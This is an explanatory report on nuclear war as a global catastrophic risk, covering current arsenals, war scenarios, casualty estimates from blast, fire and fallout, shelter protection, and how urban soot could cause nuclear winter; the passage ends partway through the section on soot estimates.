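# Nuclear war as a catastrophic risk: deaths, ecosystems, societies and human capability

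## What kind of catastrophe is nuclear war, and how are its consequences measured?

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. It has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and no other country had nuclear weapons. Nine states now have them, and researchers have spent decades estimating how a war between two of these states would affect people, harvests, governments and trade. Their estimates of deaths range from almost none to billions, largely because "nuclear war" covers everything from one warhead fired as a warning to an exchange of thousands.

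A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from reactions in atomic nuclei. A fission weapon splits heavy nuclei, such as those of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to heat light nuclei until they fuse, and it can release far more energy. A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, in kilotons (kt, thousands of tons) or megatons (Mt, millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress ordered, sorts warheads into four rough classes of 20 kt, 100 kt, 500 kt and 1 Mt. A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. An explosion at or near the ground also throws up fallout, radioactive particles that later settle out of the air.

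### Who has the weapons

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

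The stockpiles are very unequal. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated to 2026), a tally for the Federation of American Scientists, lists about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia and 3,700 for the United States. China follows with 620, France with 290, the United Kingdom with 225, India with 190, Pakistan with 170, Israel with 90 and North Korea with 60. Some of these numbers are much more certain than others. The American figure starts from a count that the US government declassified in 2024, while Israel publishes nothing. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which ended an official source of data on the two largest forces.

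The world total of nuclear warheads is far below its peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986. It still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

### From one detonation to thousands

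How much of these arsenals a war would use depends on decisions nobody can predict, so the National Academies committee drew up four scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. In the smallest, one side fires a single 20 kt warhead away from any city to show resolve. The others involve 150 warheads in a regional war (the committee had India and Pakistan in mind), 400 between the United States and China, and 2,000 between the United States and Russia. The committee generally assumed that a country would use about half of its available weapons, because some warheads would be in reserve, some launchers would be under repair, and leaders would probably escalate in steps. For the US-Chinese war, it applied this assumption only to China and matched the Chinese warheads with an equal number of American ones, a far smaller share of the US stockpile. The committee also assumed that most strikes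 would aim at military forces (counterforce targeting) rather than at cities and industry (countervalue targeting).

Studies of climate and famine mostly use two other cases: a regional war between India and Pakistan, and a full-scale war between Russia and the United States with its allies. They usually count the weapons that explode over urban targets, because burning cities produce soot. Soot here means the light-absorbing black carbon in smoke, which modellers measure in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes). Studies model the regional war at several sizes.

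| Case | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each (kt) | Total yield (Mt) | Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war | 100 | 15 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Regional war | 250 | 15 | 3.75 | 16 |
| Regional war | 250 | 50 | 12.5 | 27 |
| Regional war | 250 | 100 | 25 | 37 |
| Regional war | 500 | 100 | 50 | 47 |
| Full-scale war | 4,400 | 100 | 440 | 150 |

In the 2026 counts, India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, too few for the 500-weapon war. Modellers based the larger regional scenarios on the arsenals they expected the two countries to have in 2025. The full-scale war uses 4,400 warheads, which is more than all nine nuclear states have deployed. But it is only a little over half of the combined American and Russian stockpiles, so the total is less unrealistic than the deployed count suggests.

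The assumption about targets matters more. The yields in the committee's US-Russian scenario total about 815 Mt, nearly twice the 440 Mt in the table, but only 400 of its 2,000 warheads, carrying about 88 Mt, explode in or next to a town of more than 100,000 people. In the committee's regional war, 20 of the 150 warheads do. Two studies of a US-Russian war can therefore put very different amounts of urban fire into a climate model. The 150 Tg figure is for a war in which the two sides attack cities with about half of their arsenals. It is not a forecast of what a war would look like, and researchers also disagree about how much soot a given set of fires would send up.

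Older studies assumed far more explosive power. In 1985 the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, considered a war with up to 8,500 megatons, about ten times the yield in the committee's largest scenario. Conclusions from that period can't be applied to present arsenals without new modelling.

### Catastrophic and existential, direct and indirect

The official US vocabulary for risks of this size comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022. The provision now in the U.S. Code, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* (2022), requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of such risks. They turned to a research centre that RAND, a US policy research organisation, runs for the government. The centre's report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues' *Global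 Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, and artificial intelligence (mainly as something that makes other risks worse).

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Philosophers usually define existential risk more broadly. Nick Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic study of the subject, also included outcomes that leave people alive but permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, and Toby Ord has followed him. The broader definition suits nuclear war better. Willis and colleagues think existing arsenals are unlikely to kill everyone, but a war might still bring down civilization, and survivors might never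 rebuild it. Civilization collapse, a lasting and widespread loss of large-scale government, industry and trade, falls between the two categories because a global catastrophe could cause it, and it could then become permanent or leave people too weak to survive the next disaster.

Some researchers define a global catastrophe by a numerical threshold. A paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction sets it at more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passed this threshold. A fairly limited nuclear war could too, since Willis and colleagues put the possible prompt deaths from one in the tens of millions. They criticize the threshold for measuring only lives and money, which leaves out whether the government still works and whether survivors live in misery.

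The harm can also be divided into direct and indirect effects. Direct effects come from the explosions and their fallout, while indirect effects come later, through changes to climate, food, trade or government. The fighting might last hours, but direct deaths would continue for weeks and indirect deaths for years. The National Academies committee, whose remit excluded fallout, traced the indirect effects in sequence: detonations start fires, fires produce smoke, smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere blocks sunlight, the climate changes, and ecosystems and then societies suffer. Each step adds uncertainty, so estimates of famine are necessarily less certain than estimates of blast damage.

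Indirect effects could also turn a local war into a global catastrophe. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members said at the launch that only the larger scenarios would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that smaller ones were "context dependent". Yet according to the chapter on society in the National Academies review, even limited or regional wars may have significant effects worldwide. Both can be true, because a war may upset world trade and finance while producing much less smoke than it would take to cool the whole planet.

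### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues compared six very different hazards by collecting published, unclassified research on each and sorting the harm into four categories. Because the evidence on probability is too limited for most of these risks, they did not use probability multiplied by damage as their main measure.

| Category | What it covers | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
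| Ecosystem instability | Disruption of the natural systems that make the Earth habitable and support people | Minor degradation; significant degradation; a shift to a different kind of ecosystem; destruction |
| Societal instability | Disruption of economic systems and of government | Economic losses and failures of government, of varying size |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health or having some control over their surroundings | Minor, significant or complete loss |

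A rough order of magnitude is enough for measuring deaths. Ratings for the other three categories also include geographic extent (regional or less, continental, hemispheric, global) and duration (years or less, decades, centuries or more). For example, significant damage to ecosystems across one hemisphere for a few years would get a different rating from slighter damage everywhere for centuries.

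Nuclear war could fall at any of the four levels of the mortality scale. A single large weapon over a dense city could kill millions. A limited war could kill tens of millions, and an all-out war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions directly and billions more indirectly. Any estimate of the death toll therefore applies only to a particular war.

Willis and colleagues argue that a disaster can kill comparatively few people and still be a catastrophe if it damages government and social life so badly that civil society stops functioning. Planners who look only at lives lost may also miss chances to reduce the harm, and research on risk perception shows that people care about economic damage, the environment and working institutions as well as the number of dead. A nuclear explosion high above a continent produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy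 that poses little direct danger to living things. A count of direct deaths from such an attack would be near zero, even though the pulse could badly damage electronics and power grids across a vast area.

### Weak points of the framework

The table lists reduced capability but gives no unit for it. Willis and colleagues call it the hardest of the four to define, because it raises the question of what people would agree is a diminished human life. They included it as something to consider, without trying to measure it. This allows for different theories of wellbeing, but it also means that two analysts could call the loss from the same war "significant" and mean quite different things.

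Other researchers have used a narrower measure so that they can quantify the harm. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports on a Lancet Commission of 37 experts who compared 17 threats to health from 2025 to 2100 in disability-adjusted life years, which count years of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Unlike the RAND categories, this unit puts a death and a lifelong injury on one scale. It does not measure whether survivors have any say in how the ration office or the local militia treats them.

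Focusing on direct effects is a bigger problem for nuclear war than for most hazards. Willis and colleagues chose that focus for all six of their assessments, though they grant that indirect effects deserve attention. They estimate that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, so leaving out indirect deaths can lower its place on the mortality scale by a whole level. They don't apply the focus strictly, since they also discuss nuclear winter, the lasting global cooling that soot from city fires could cause. But they have low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization, or whether people would recover from such a collapse.

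Harm in one of the four categories can also worsen harm in another. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance are now so closely linked that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures far from any explosion and overwhelm governments just when people most needed them. If crops fail, a state that can still ration and import food will lose fewer people than one that cannot, so part of the death toll depends on societal instability, which is rated separately. Adding the categories together would therefore count some harm twice, while assessing each alone would miss their combined effects. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear conflict, and that nobody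 can yet produce an assessment that covers all the effects.

An example from Willis and colleagues shows that the separation is hard even for deaths near the targets. An attacker who aims at military sites and tries to spare civilians could still leave huge numbers of people with burns and broken bones. Many of them would live if they reached a working hospital in time, but after a nuclear attack there might not be one. People whose injuries the attacker's planners had counted as survivable would then die.

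## How many people would blast, fire and radiation kill?

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby with heat, blast, radiation and fire, and its fallout can kill others hundreds of kilometres downwind. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes these direct effects as better understood than nuclear winter. Researchers learned much of the physics from weapons tests. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India*, count about 520 explosions above ground before a treaty banned them in 1963. But the test sites had little that could burn and no city populations, so researchers have to infer deaths in a modern city from what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their estimates for the same attack can differ fourfold.

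### Heat, blast, radiation and fire

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about 50 percent of its energy as blast, 35 percent as heat and 15 percent as radiation, according to *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on the National Academies review. The heat reaches people first because it travels at the speed of light. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared it to a two-second flash from an enormous sunlamp. The office calculated that on a clear day a 1 Mt explosion could cause third-degree burns, which destroy the skin, up to 8 km away, and blistering second-degree burns at 10 km. In its example of a 1 Mt explosion in Detroit, estimated deaths from burns ranged from 1,000 to 190,000, depending on visibility and on whether 1 percent or 25 percent of people were directly exposed to the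 fireball.

The blast arrives seconds later, as a jump in air pressure and a violent wind. Engineers measure the jump in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal pressure. Most people killed by the blast die because a building collapses on them or the wind throws them into something. Few die from the pressure itself, because a human body can withstand about 30 psi. At 5 psi, the wall of a two-storey house takes a force of more than 180 tons, the wind blows at about 255 km/h, and most houses fall down. A person in a house has an even chance of dying at 3.5 psi if standing and at 7 psi if lying down.

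The explosion also gives off a burst of prompt radiation. A dose of 450 rem (a unit of biological damage, equal to a hundredth of a sievert) received over a short time kills about half of people, usually after some weeks of illness. At 300 rem about a tenth die, and at 600 rem about nine-tenths. Air absorbs this radiation so well that its reach grows slowly as weapons get bigger. A 1 kt explosion delivers 600 rem out to about 800 m, nearly twice as far as it produces a blast pressure of 5 psi. A 1 Mt explosion on the ground delivers 600 rem out to 2.7 km but produces 5 psi out to 4.3 km, so blast would kill most of the people whom the radiation could have killed.

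Heat from the explosion shines through windows and ignites beds and sofas, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines, heaters and electrical circuits. Separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in wind from all sides and can suffocate people in shelters. They can also merge into a conflagration, which spreads along a front slowly enough for people who can walk to escape. At Hiroshima, a firestorm began about 20 minutes after the explosion and burned 11 to 13 square kilometres. American war planners nevertheless calculated damage from blast and ignored fire, because fire depends on weather and details of construction and is hard to predict.

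### How the reach grows with yield

A shock wave spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The radius at which blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield:

r₂ = r₁ × (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/3)

Multiplying the yield by eight doubles the blast radius and quadruples the area affected by blast. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so in clear air its radius grows roughly with the square root of the yield, and the area it can set alight grows roughly in proportion to the yield. From Hiroshima's 15 kt to 1 Mt, the blast radius grows about fourfold and the heat radius about eightfold, so fire matters more with large weapons than it did in 1945.

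The cube-root rule also means that several small warheads destroy a larger area than one large warhead with the same total yield. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that ten 40 kt warheads, 0.4 Mt in all, cause blast damage over as large an area as a single 1.17 Mt weapon.

### Ground bursts and fallout

An attacker also chooses the height of the explosion. An airburst, in which the fireball stays clear of the ground, spreads moderate blast over the widest area, so it suits attacks on cities and factories. A ground burst produces the highest pressures close in, so it suits attacks on hardened targets such as missile silos. In the Detroit example, a 1 Mt ground burst would kill about 220,000 people, and an airburst nearly twice as many.

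The ground burst, however, produces more local fallout. Its fireball sucks up soil, radioactive material condenses on the particles, and much of it comes down within a day in a long plume downwind. An airburst sends most of its radioactivity high into the atmosphere, and it settles thinly across much of the world over months or years. From Detroit, a south-west wind would carry the ground burst's plume over sparsely populated Canadian farmland, and a north-west wind over Cleveland and Pittsburgh.

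Radiation from fallout declines quickly at first, then more slowly. If R is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is about R × t^(−1.2), so every sevenfold increase in time brings a tenfold drop. A place with 1,000 rem per hour at one hour would have 100 at seven hours, 10 at 49 hours and 1 after two weeks. By this formula, someone who stayed in the open there from the first hour would receive about two-thirds of their six-month dose in the first two days. Someone who stayed outdoors there only from the end of the second week would still receive about 200 rem over the next two weeks. Without a clean-up, radiation in the Detroit plume would take three to ten years to fall to peacetime safety limits.

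### A 100 kt airburst over a city

A 100 kt airburst over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the density that the Office of Technology Assessment assumed for Leningrad, would expose about 330,000 people to a blast overpressure of at least 5 psi. A 1 Mt airburst at 2,400 m produces 5 psi out to 7.0 km. Both distances scale with the cube root of yield, so a 100 kt burst at about 1,100 m produces 5 psi out to 3.25 km, a circle of about 33 square kilometres.

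As a shortcut for estimating deaths, some analysts assume that as many people survive inside the 5 psi circle as die outside it, so the number of dead equals the number of people inside. This gives about 330,000 deaths, without allowing for a mass fire. The estimate is proportional to population density. The most crowded districts in Toon and colleagues' study hold at least 37,000 people per square kilometre, which would raise the total to 1.2 million.

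### What happened in 1945

The shortcut and nearly every other casualty model rest on Hiroshima, where the number of dead is disputed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, found that published figures cluster around two totals. The low total, 110,000 (70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki), comes from US government and military studies in the 1940s. The high total, 210,000 (140,000 and 70,000), comes from a group of Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s. The city of Hiroshima uses the higher figure, putting its deaths up to December 1945 at about 140,000, give or take 10,000. Experts made that estimate in 1976 for an appeal to the United Nations (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Why don’t we know the exact death toll from the bombing?*).

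Nobody could count the bodies, so the American investigators estimated the death rate at each distance, partly from school records, and applied those rates to the number of people they thought had been in the city. That number was the main weakness, because the wartime statistics left out commuters, Korean forced labourers and others, whom the later group tried to add. Stafford Warren, who led the American survey, told Congress he had no figures that were "more than a guess". Wellerstein sees no way to tell which total is right and warns against taking the midpoint.

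Casualty models depend more on the death rate at each distance than on total deaths. The rates should be more reliable than the totals, because people missing from the records are left out of both the death count and the population count. But the rates come from a single 15 kt explosion in a Japanese city of the 1940s, and most modern warheads are several times more powerful.

### Blast models and fire models

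Estimates of deaths from larger weapons usually extrapolate from Hiroshima by assuming that a given blast pressure kills the same share of people whatever the yield. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, 1986) compares this "overpressure" model with one in which fire causes most of the deaths. The fire model draws on Postol's argument that a megaton explosion would start fires over so wide an area that people in the middle could not get out before the fires merged. It assumes that everyone inside the burning area dies, except in the outermost 2 km, where half die and a third are severely injured, roughly as in Hiroshima's burned zone.

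The fire model's estimate of deaths depends on how far the fire spreads. Hiroshima's burned zone had a radius of about 2 km, which scales to 8 km at 1 Mt under the cube-root rule. If heat starts fires well beyond the zone of heavy blast damage, the radius could be 12 or even 15 km. Daugherty and colleagues used all three radii to model an attack with one 1 Mt airburst over the centre of each of the 100 largest US urban areas. The fire model gave 23 million deaths for 8 km, 42 million for 12 km and 56 million for 15 km, compared with 14 million from the overpressure model.

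The same method raises the estimated deaths in the 100 kt example from 330,000 to about 600,000. Toon and colleagues take the area at risk of fire as 13 square kilometres at 15 kt and scale it in proportion to yield, which gives 87 square kilometres at 100 kt, a circle of radius 5.25 km. The higher estimate assumes that everyone within 3.25 km of the centre dies, along with half the people in the rest of the circle.

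Whether such a fire would develop depends on the city. A firestorm is thought to need about 40 kg of burnable material per square metre. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a typical American suburb has about 10 kg per square metre, and it considered Leningrad's newer, widely spaced apartment blocks unlikely to burn. Toon and colleagues estimate that the big cities of India and Pakistan generally exceed the threshold. The higher death tolls are therefore more plausible for a dense South Asian city centre than for suburban Atlanta.

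### Estimates for whole wars

In 2007 Toon and colleagues estimated that 100 weapons of 15 kt, half on Indian and half on Pakistani cities, would kill about 22 million people. They raised this to 27 million in 2019 using newer population data. In their larger scenario, 150 weapons explode over Indian cities and 100 over Pakistani ones, killing about 50 million people if the yields are 15 kt, almost 100 million at 50 kt and about 125 million at 100 kt. India would lose two to three times as many people as Pakistan, but Pakistan would lose about twice as large a share of its urban population. Deaths rise more slowly than yield because larger explosions reach thinly populated suburbs, and because the biggest cities come first on the target list.

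These estimates are for a severe war. The scenario assumes larger arsenals than the two countries have in 2026 and a mass fire in every city hit. But the estimates leave out deaths from fallout, which Toon and colleagues think could exceed their totals if some of the weapons aimed at military sites exploded on the ground.

The best-known recent estimate for a war between the United States and Russia comes from *Plan A*, a 2019 simulation by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which found 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured (Glaser 2022). The simulated war starts in Europe and escalates from battlefield weapons to strikes on nuclear forces and finally on cities, with each side firing 5 to 10 warheads at each of the other's 30 most populous urban centres. The team estimated casualties with NUKEMAP, an online calculator of weapon effects, and included only acute deaths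 from the explosions (YubaNet). Glaser, who helped develop the simulation, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that it is neither a forecast nor the most likely case.

| Estimate | Attack | Deaths (millions) | Treatment of fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Thousands of Soviet warheads on US military and economic targets | 20–165 | Included, first 30 days only |
| Daugherty and colleagues | 100 airbursts of 1 Mt on US city centres | 14–56 | Negligible for airbursts |
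| Daugherty and colleagues | Nearly 3,000 Soviet warheads on US nuclear forces | 13–34 | Included, with later cancers |
| Toon and colleagues | 250 warheads on Indian and Pakistani cities | 50–125 | Left out |
| Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security | Escalating US-Russian war | 34 | Left out |

The first row is much higher than the last partly because most of the Soviet warheads in it had yields of a megaton or more and many exploded on the ground. Its upper end applies to the arsenals of the 1970s. The toll of a modern war could still exceed the Princeton figure, which covers strikes on only 60 urban centres and leaves out fallout.

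### Attacks on military targets

About 93 percent of the casualties in Plan A come from the 45 minutes in which the two sides attack cities, and the other 6.2 million come from everything before that. These figures exclude fallout. Estimates that include it suggest that even a war confined to military targets would cause many civilian casualties.

The US Defense Department repeatedly raised its estimates of the human toll of a limited nuclear attack. In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that such an attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. By September, he estimated about a million deaths from an attack on missile silos and another 500,000 from one on bomber bases. Outside reviewers objected that the department had assumed an attack poorly designed to destroy the silos, and a population that knew where its shelters were and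 had a month's supplies in them. After new calculations, the department gave a range of 3.2 to 16.3 million in 1975.

Daugherty and colleagues estimated 13 to 34 million deaths from a similar attack. They added command posts, weapons stores and naval bases to the targets, allowed for mass fires and lower human resistance to radiation, and counted 1 to 8 million later deaths from cancer. In their calculation, the strikes on missile silos kill at most 200,000 people by blast and fire but 2 to 15 million by fallout, with the wind accounting for much of the range. At bomber bases, blast and fire kill more people than fallout because many of the bases are close to cities.

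Deliberate attacks on people would still kill more. The Office of Technology Assessment reported calculations in which targeting the population killed 20 to 30 million more people on each side. But a policy of not targeting cities may not reduce deaths much when the chosen targets are inside them. In the 100-warhead comparison, aiming at arms factories instead of city centres lowered deaths in the overpressure model only from 14 million to 11 million.

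### Why many of the injured would die

Most of these estimates list the injured separately from the dead, as if they would survive. In the Detroit example, where the rest of the country is intact and sends help, a single ground burst injures nearly half a million people. The area's 63 hospitals had about 18,000 beds, but more than half of these are inside the 5 psi circle and many others are in badly damaged buildings. About 5,000 beds remain, one for every hundred injured people. Debris blocks the streets, and for days most of the injured have only their neighbours to treat them.

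Burns are the hardest injuries to cope with. Third-degree burns over a quarter of the body are usually fatal without prompt specialist care. In 1977 the United States had 1,000 to 2,000 beds for severe burns, and one nuclear weapon could produce more than 10,000 such cases. No plausible increase in beds since then would be enough after attacks on dozens of cities.

Injuries also make each other worse. Animal experiments show that 100 rem of radiation, a dose that most healthy people would survive, can stop the blood from recovering after a serious burn. Casualty models usually count only the effect most likely to kill at each distance, so they miss many of these later deaths. Daugherty and colleagues tested part of this problem by lowering the radiation dose assumed to kill half of those exposed. Official estimates used 450 rem, but a reanalysis of Hiroshima, where survivors had other injuries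 and little care, suggested about 220. Lowering the dose from 450 to 250 rem roughly doubled deaths from radiation sickness in their modeled attack on US nuclear forces, from 5–6 million to 9–14 million.

A small drop in survival among the injured can therefore add many deaths. If a quarter of the injured in Plan A died, the death toll would rise from 34 million to about 48 million.

### Warning, shelter and evacuation

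Even without warning, the number of deaths depends on the hour of the attack. Downtown Detroit had about 15,000 residents at night and more than 200,000 people on a working day, and a daytime explosion there would kill about 130,000 more people than one at night. With several days' warning, a government could try to evacuate its cities. The table shows Defense Department estimates, collected by the Office of Technology Assessment, of US deaths from an all-out Soviet attack in which every weapon explodes on the ground.

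| What people do | US deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| No civil defence | 155–165 |
| Use existing shelters near home | 110–145 |
| Evacuate the cities beforehand | 40–55 |

The last row holds only if the evacuation goes well. Evacuees would need food, water and protection from fallout at their destination, and an attack while they were on the road could kill more of them than if they had stayed at home. An evacuation might also convince the enemy that war was coming.

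Simple shelters can protect people from fallout. About 18 inches (45 cm) of packed earth cuts the radiation tenfold. A shelter's protection factor is the outdoor dose divided by the dose inside. It is about 2.5 for a wooden house, 5 for a brick one and 10 to 20 for a basement. If the outdoor dose over the first week were 4,000 rem, people in a basement with a factor of 10 would receive 400 rem, and nearly half might die. With 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls, they would receive 40 rem and would not fall ill. In US government studies of a Soviet attack on nuclear forces, estimated deaths were 22 million if people had a protection factor of 3 and 2 million if everyone had a factor of at least 25.

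Few people would get the full benefit of a shelter. Even with a perfect shelter, someone who stays inside for two days and then goes out for two hours a day has an effective protection factor of only about 20, and contaminated food and water lower it further. Daugherty and colleagues therefore assumed a factor of 3 for half the population and 10 for the rest. A fallout shelter gives little protection from a nearby blast, and a blast shelter can become unbearably hot or run out of air under a large fire. People might have to stay inside for a few days to more than a month, with only the water they had brought. Without a radiation meter, they could not tell when it was safe to leave, and someone who began to vomit might not know whether the cause was radiation, infection or shock.

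## How could smoke from burning cities cool the Earth, and how much smoke would there be?

Mass fires in a bombed city would kill many people there, and their smoke could harm people on other continents. A nuclear winter would follow only if enough soot reached the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, where it could block sunlight for years. Climate modellers largely agree that several teragrams of soot at that height would noticeably cool the Earth. They disagree about how much would get there, and estimates for the same war differ by up to a thousandfold depending on which published inputs are used.

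### From a burning city to a colder planet

If the fires in a bombed city merge into a firestorm, hot air rises in a single tall column. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the usual conditions for a firestorm, drawn from the mass fires of the Second World War: at least 1.3 square kilometres burning, half the buildings there alight at once, at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, and wind below 3.6 metres per second.

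A large fire uses oxygen faster than the surrounding air can supply it, so part of the carbon burns incompletely and becomes soot. Fires also give off organic particles, which tend to reflect sunlight rather than absorb it. The hot air rising from the fire carries both upward. In humid air, water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher and can build a thunderstorm over the fire. Rain from the storm washes some of the soot back down.

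How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain and settling remove smoke from the troposphere, the layer that contains the weather, within days or weeks. Particles can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer above, because it has no rain and it gets warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing. The boundary between the two layers is at about 11 km over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 km over India and Pakistan, so smoke from South Asian cities must rise further to reach the stratosphere.

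Soot that a fire doesn't lift all the way to the stratosphere can still get there, because sunlight heats the particles, which warm the surrounding air and make it rise. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss* (2014), Mills and colleagues simulated the smallest regional war, with 100 weapons of 15 kt. The simulation began with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13.5 km, below the South Asian stratosphere, and 60 to 70 percent of it rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

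Winds then spread the soot around the world. It absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have warmed the ground, so the surface cools while the upper stratosphere heats, by more than 80°C in Mills and colleagues' simulation. This heating also destroys ozone. Land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, but once the oceans have cooled, they can keep temperatures down for decades after the smoke clears. Rainfall starts to change within about two weeks.

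Removal from the stratosphere is gradual. If M₀ is the starting mass of soot, the mass left after t years is roughly

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the e-folding time, is the time it takes for the mass to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years, against 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. With the longer time, 5 Tg would shrink to 1.6 Tg after a decade, and with a time of 4 years to 0.4 Tg. Their model assumes that soot particles never clump together. Clumping could bring the soot down sooner.

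### Four decades of estimates

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that nuclear attacks would set fire to the forests around cities and produce thick but short-lived smoke. A year later Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan argued that the cities themselves would burn. They calculated that smoke from cities, which hold far more fuel than forests, could rise high enough to stay up for years. Their study, known as TTAPS from their initials, gave nuclear winter its name (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020, *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*).

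TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not represent winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. The US government also studied the question. A 1983 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect" the temperature of the atmosphere, and a 1988 study by several agencies projected severe disruption of food supplies. Both are among the declassified documents that Burr (2024) edited for the National Security Archive, a research library. President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

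Alan Robock's group at Rutgers University and Brian Toon's at the University of Colorado revived the subject in 2007 by applying modern climate models to it. Until then, most of the worry had been about a war between superpowers. Robock and colleagues' *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) concluded that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on subtropical cities, with less than 0.03 percent of the explosive yield then in the world's arsenals, could cool the world for years. In the simulation, strong subtropical sunlight lifted the smoke so high that the climate change lasted longer than in the old superpower scenarios, though it was weaker.

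### How much cooling 5 Tg and 150 Tg would cause

Toon and colleagues' 2019 study estimated that 5 Tg of soot would lower the global average temperature by 1.25°C for several years and by 0.5°C for more than a decade. Mills and colleagues found that average surface temperatures would be the coldest in 1,000 years, and that growing seasons would be up to 40 days shorter in the second to fifth years. Harvests could suffer more than an average cooling of one or two degrees suggests, because a single frost can kill a crop.

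In *Nuclear winter revisited* (2007), Robock, Oman and Stenchikov calculate that 150 Tg of smoke, the usual figure for a full-scale war, would cool the Earth by 7 to 8°C for years, with 4°C of cooling remaining after a decade. The last ice age, at its coldest, was roughly 5 to 6°C colder than preindustrial times. Tegmark notes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that theirs was the first nuclear winter calculation to include a full model of ocean circulation and to run for ten years.

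Thirty times as much soot causes only about six times as much cooling. The National Academies committee explains that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, because any further soot has less light left to absorb. An error in the soot estimate matters less for a very large war than for a regional one. If the true figure for a full-scale war were 75 Tg, the cooling would still be severe, but if a regional war produced 0.5 Tg instead of 5 Tg, the cooling might be hard to detect.

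These results come from only a few models. The teams on both sides of the soot dispute used the Community Earth System Model, so their similar climate results are weak evidence that the model is right. Later studies often reuse existing simulations. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) takes its 5 Tg and 150 Tg cases from simulations that other teams published in 2021 and 2025.

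### The soot estimate as a product of five numbers

A climate model needs an amount of soot to start from, and the estimate is a simple multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

One hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's, about 13 km² each, would cover 1,300 km². With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, that area holds 13 Tg of fuel. If all of it burns and 2 percent becomes soot, the fires produce 0.26 Tg of soot. If 6 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, that is 0.016 Tg, or 16,000 tonnes. The table compares this with two calculations that assume more fuel and smoke that rises more strongly.

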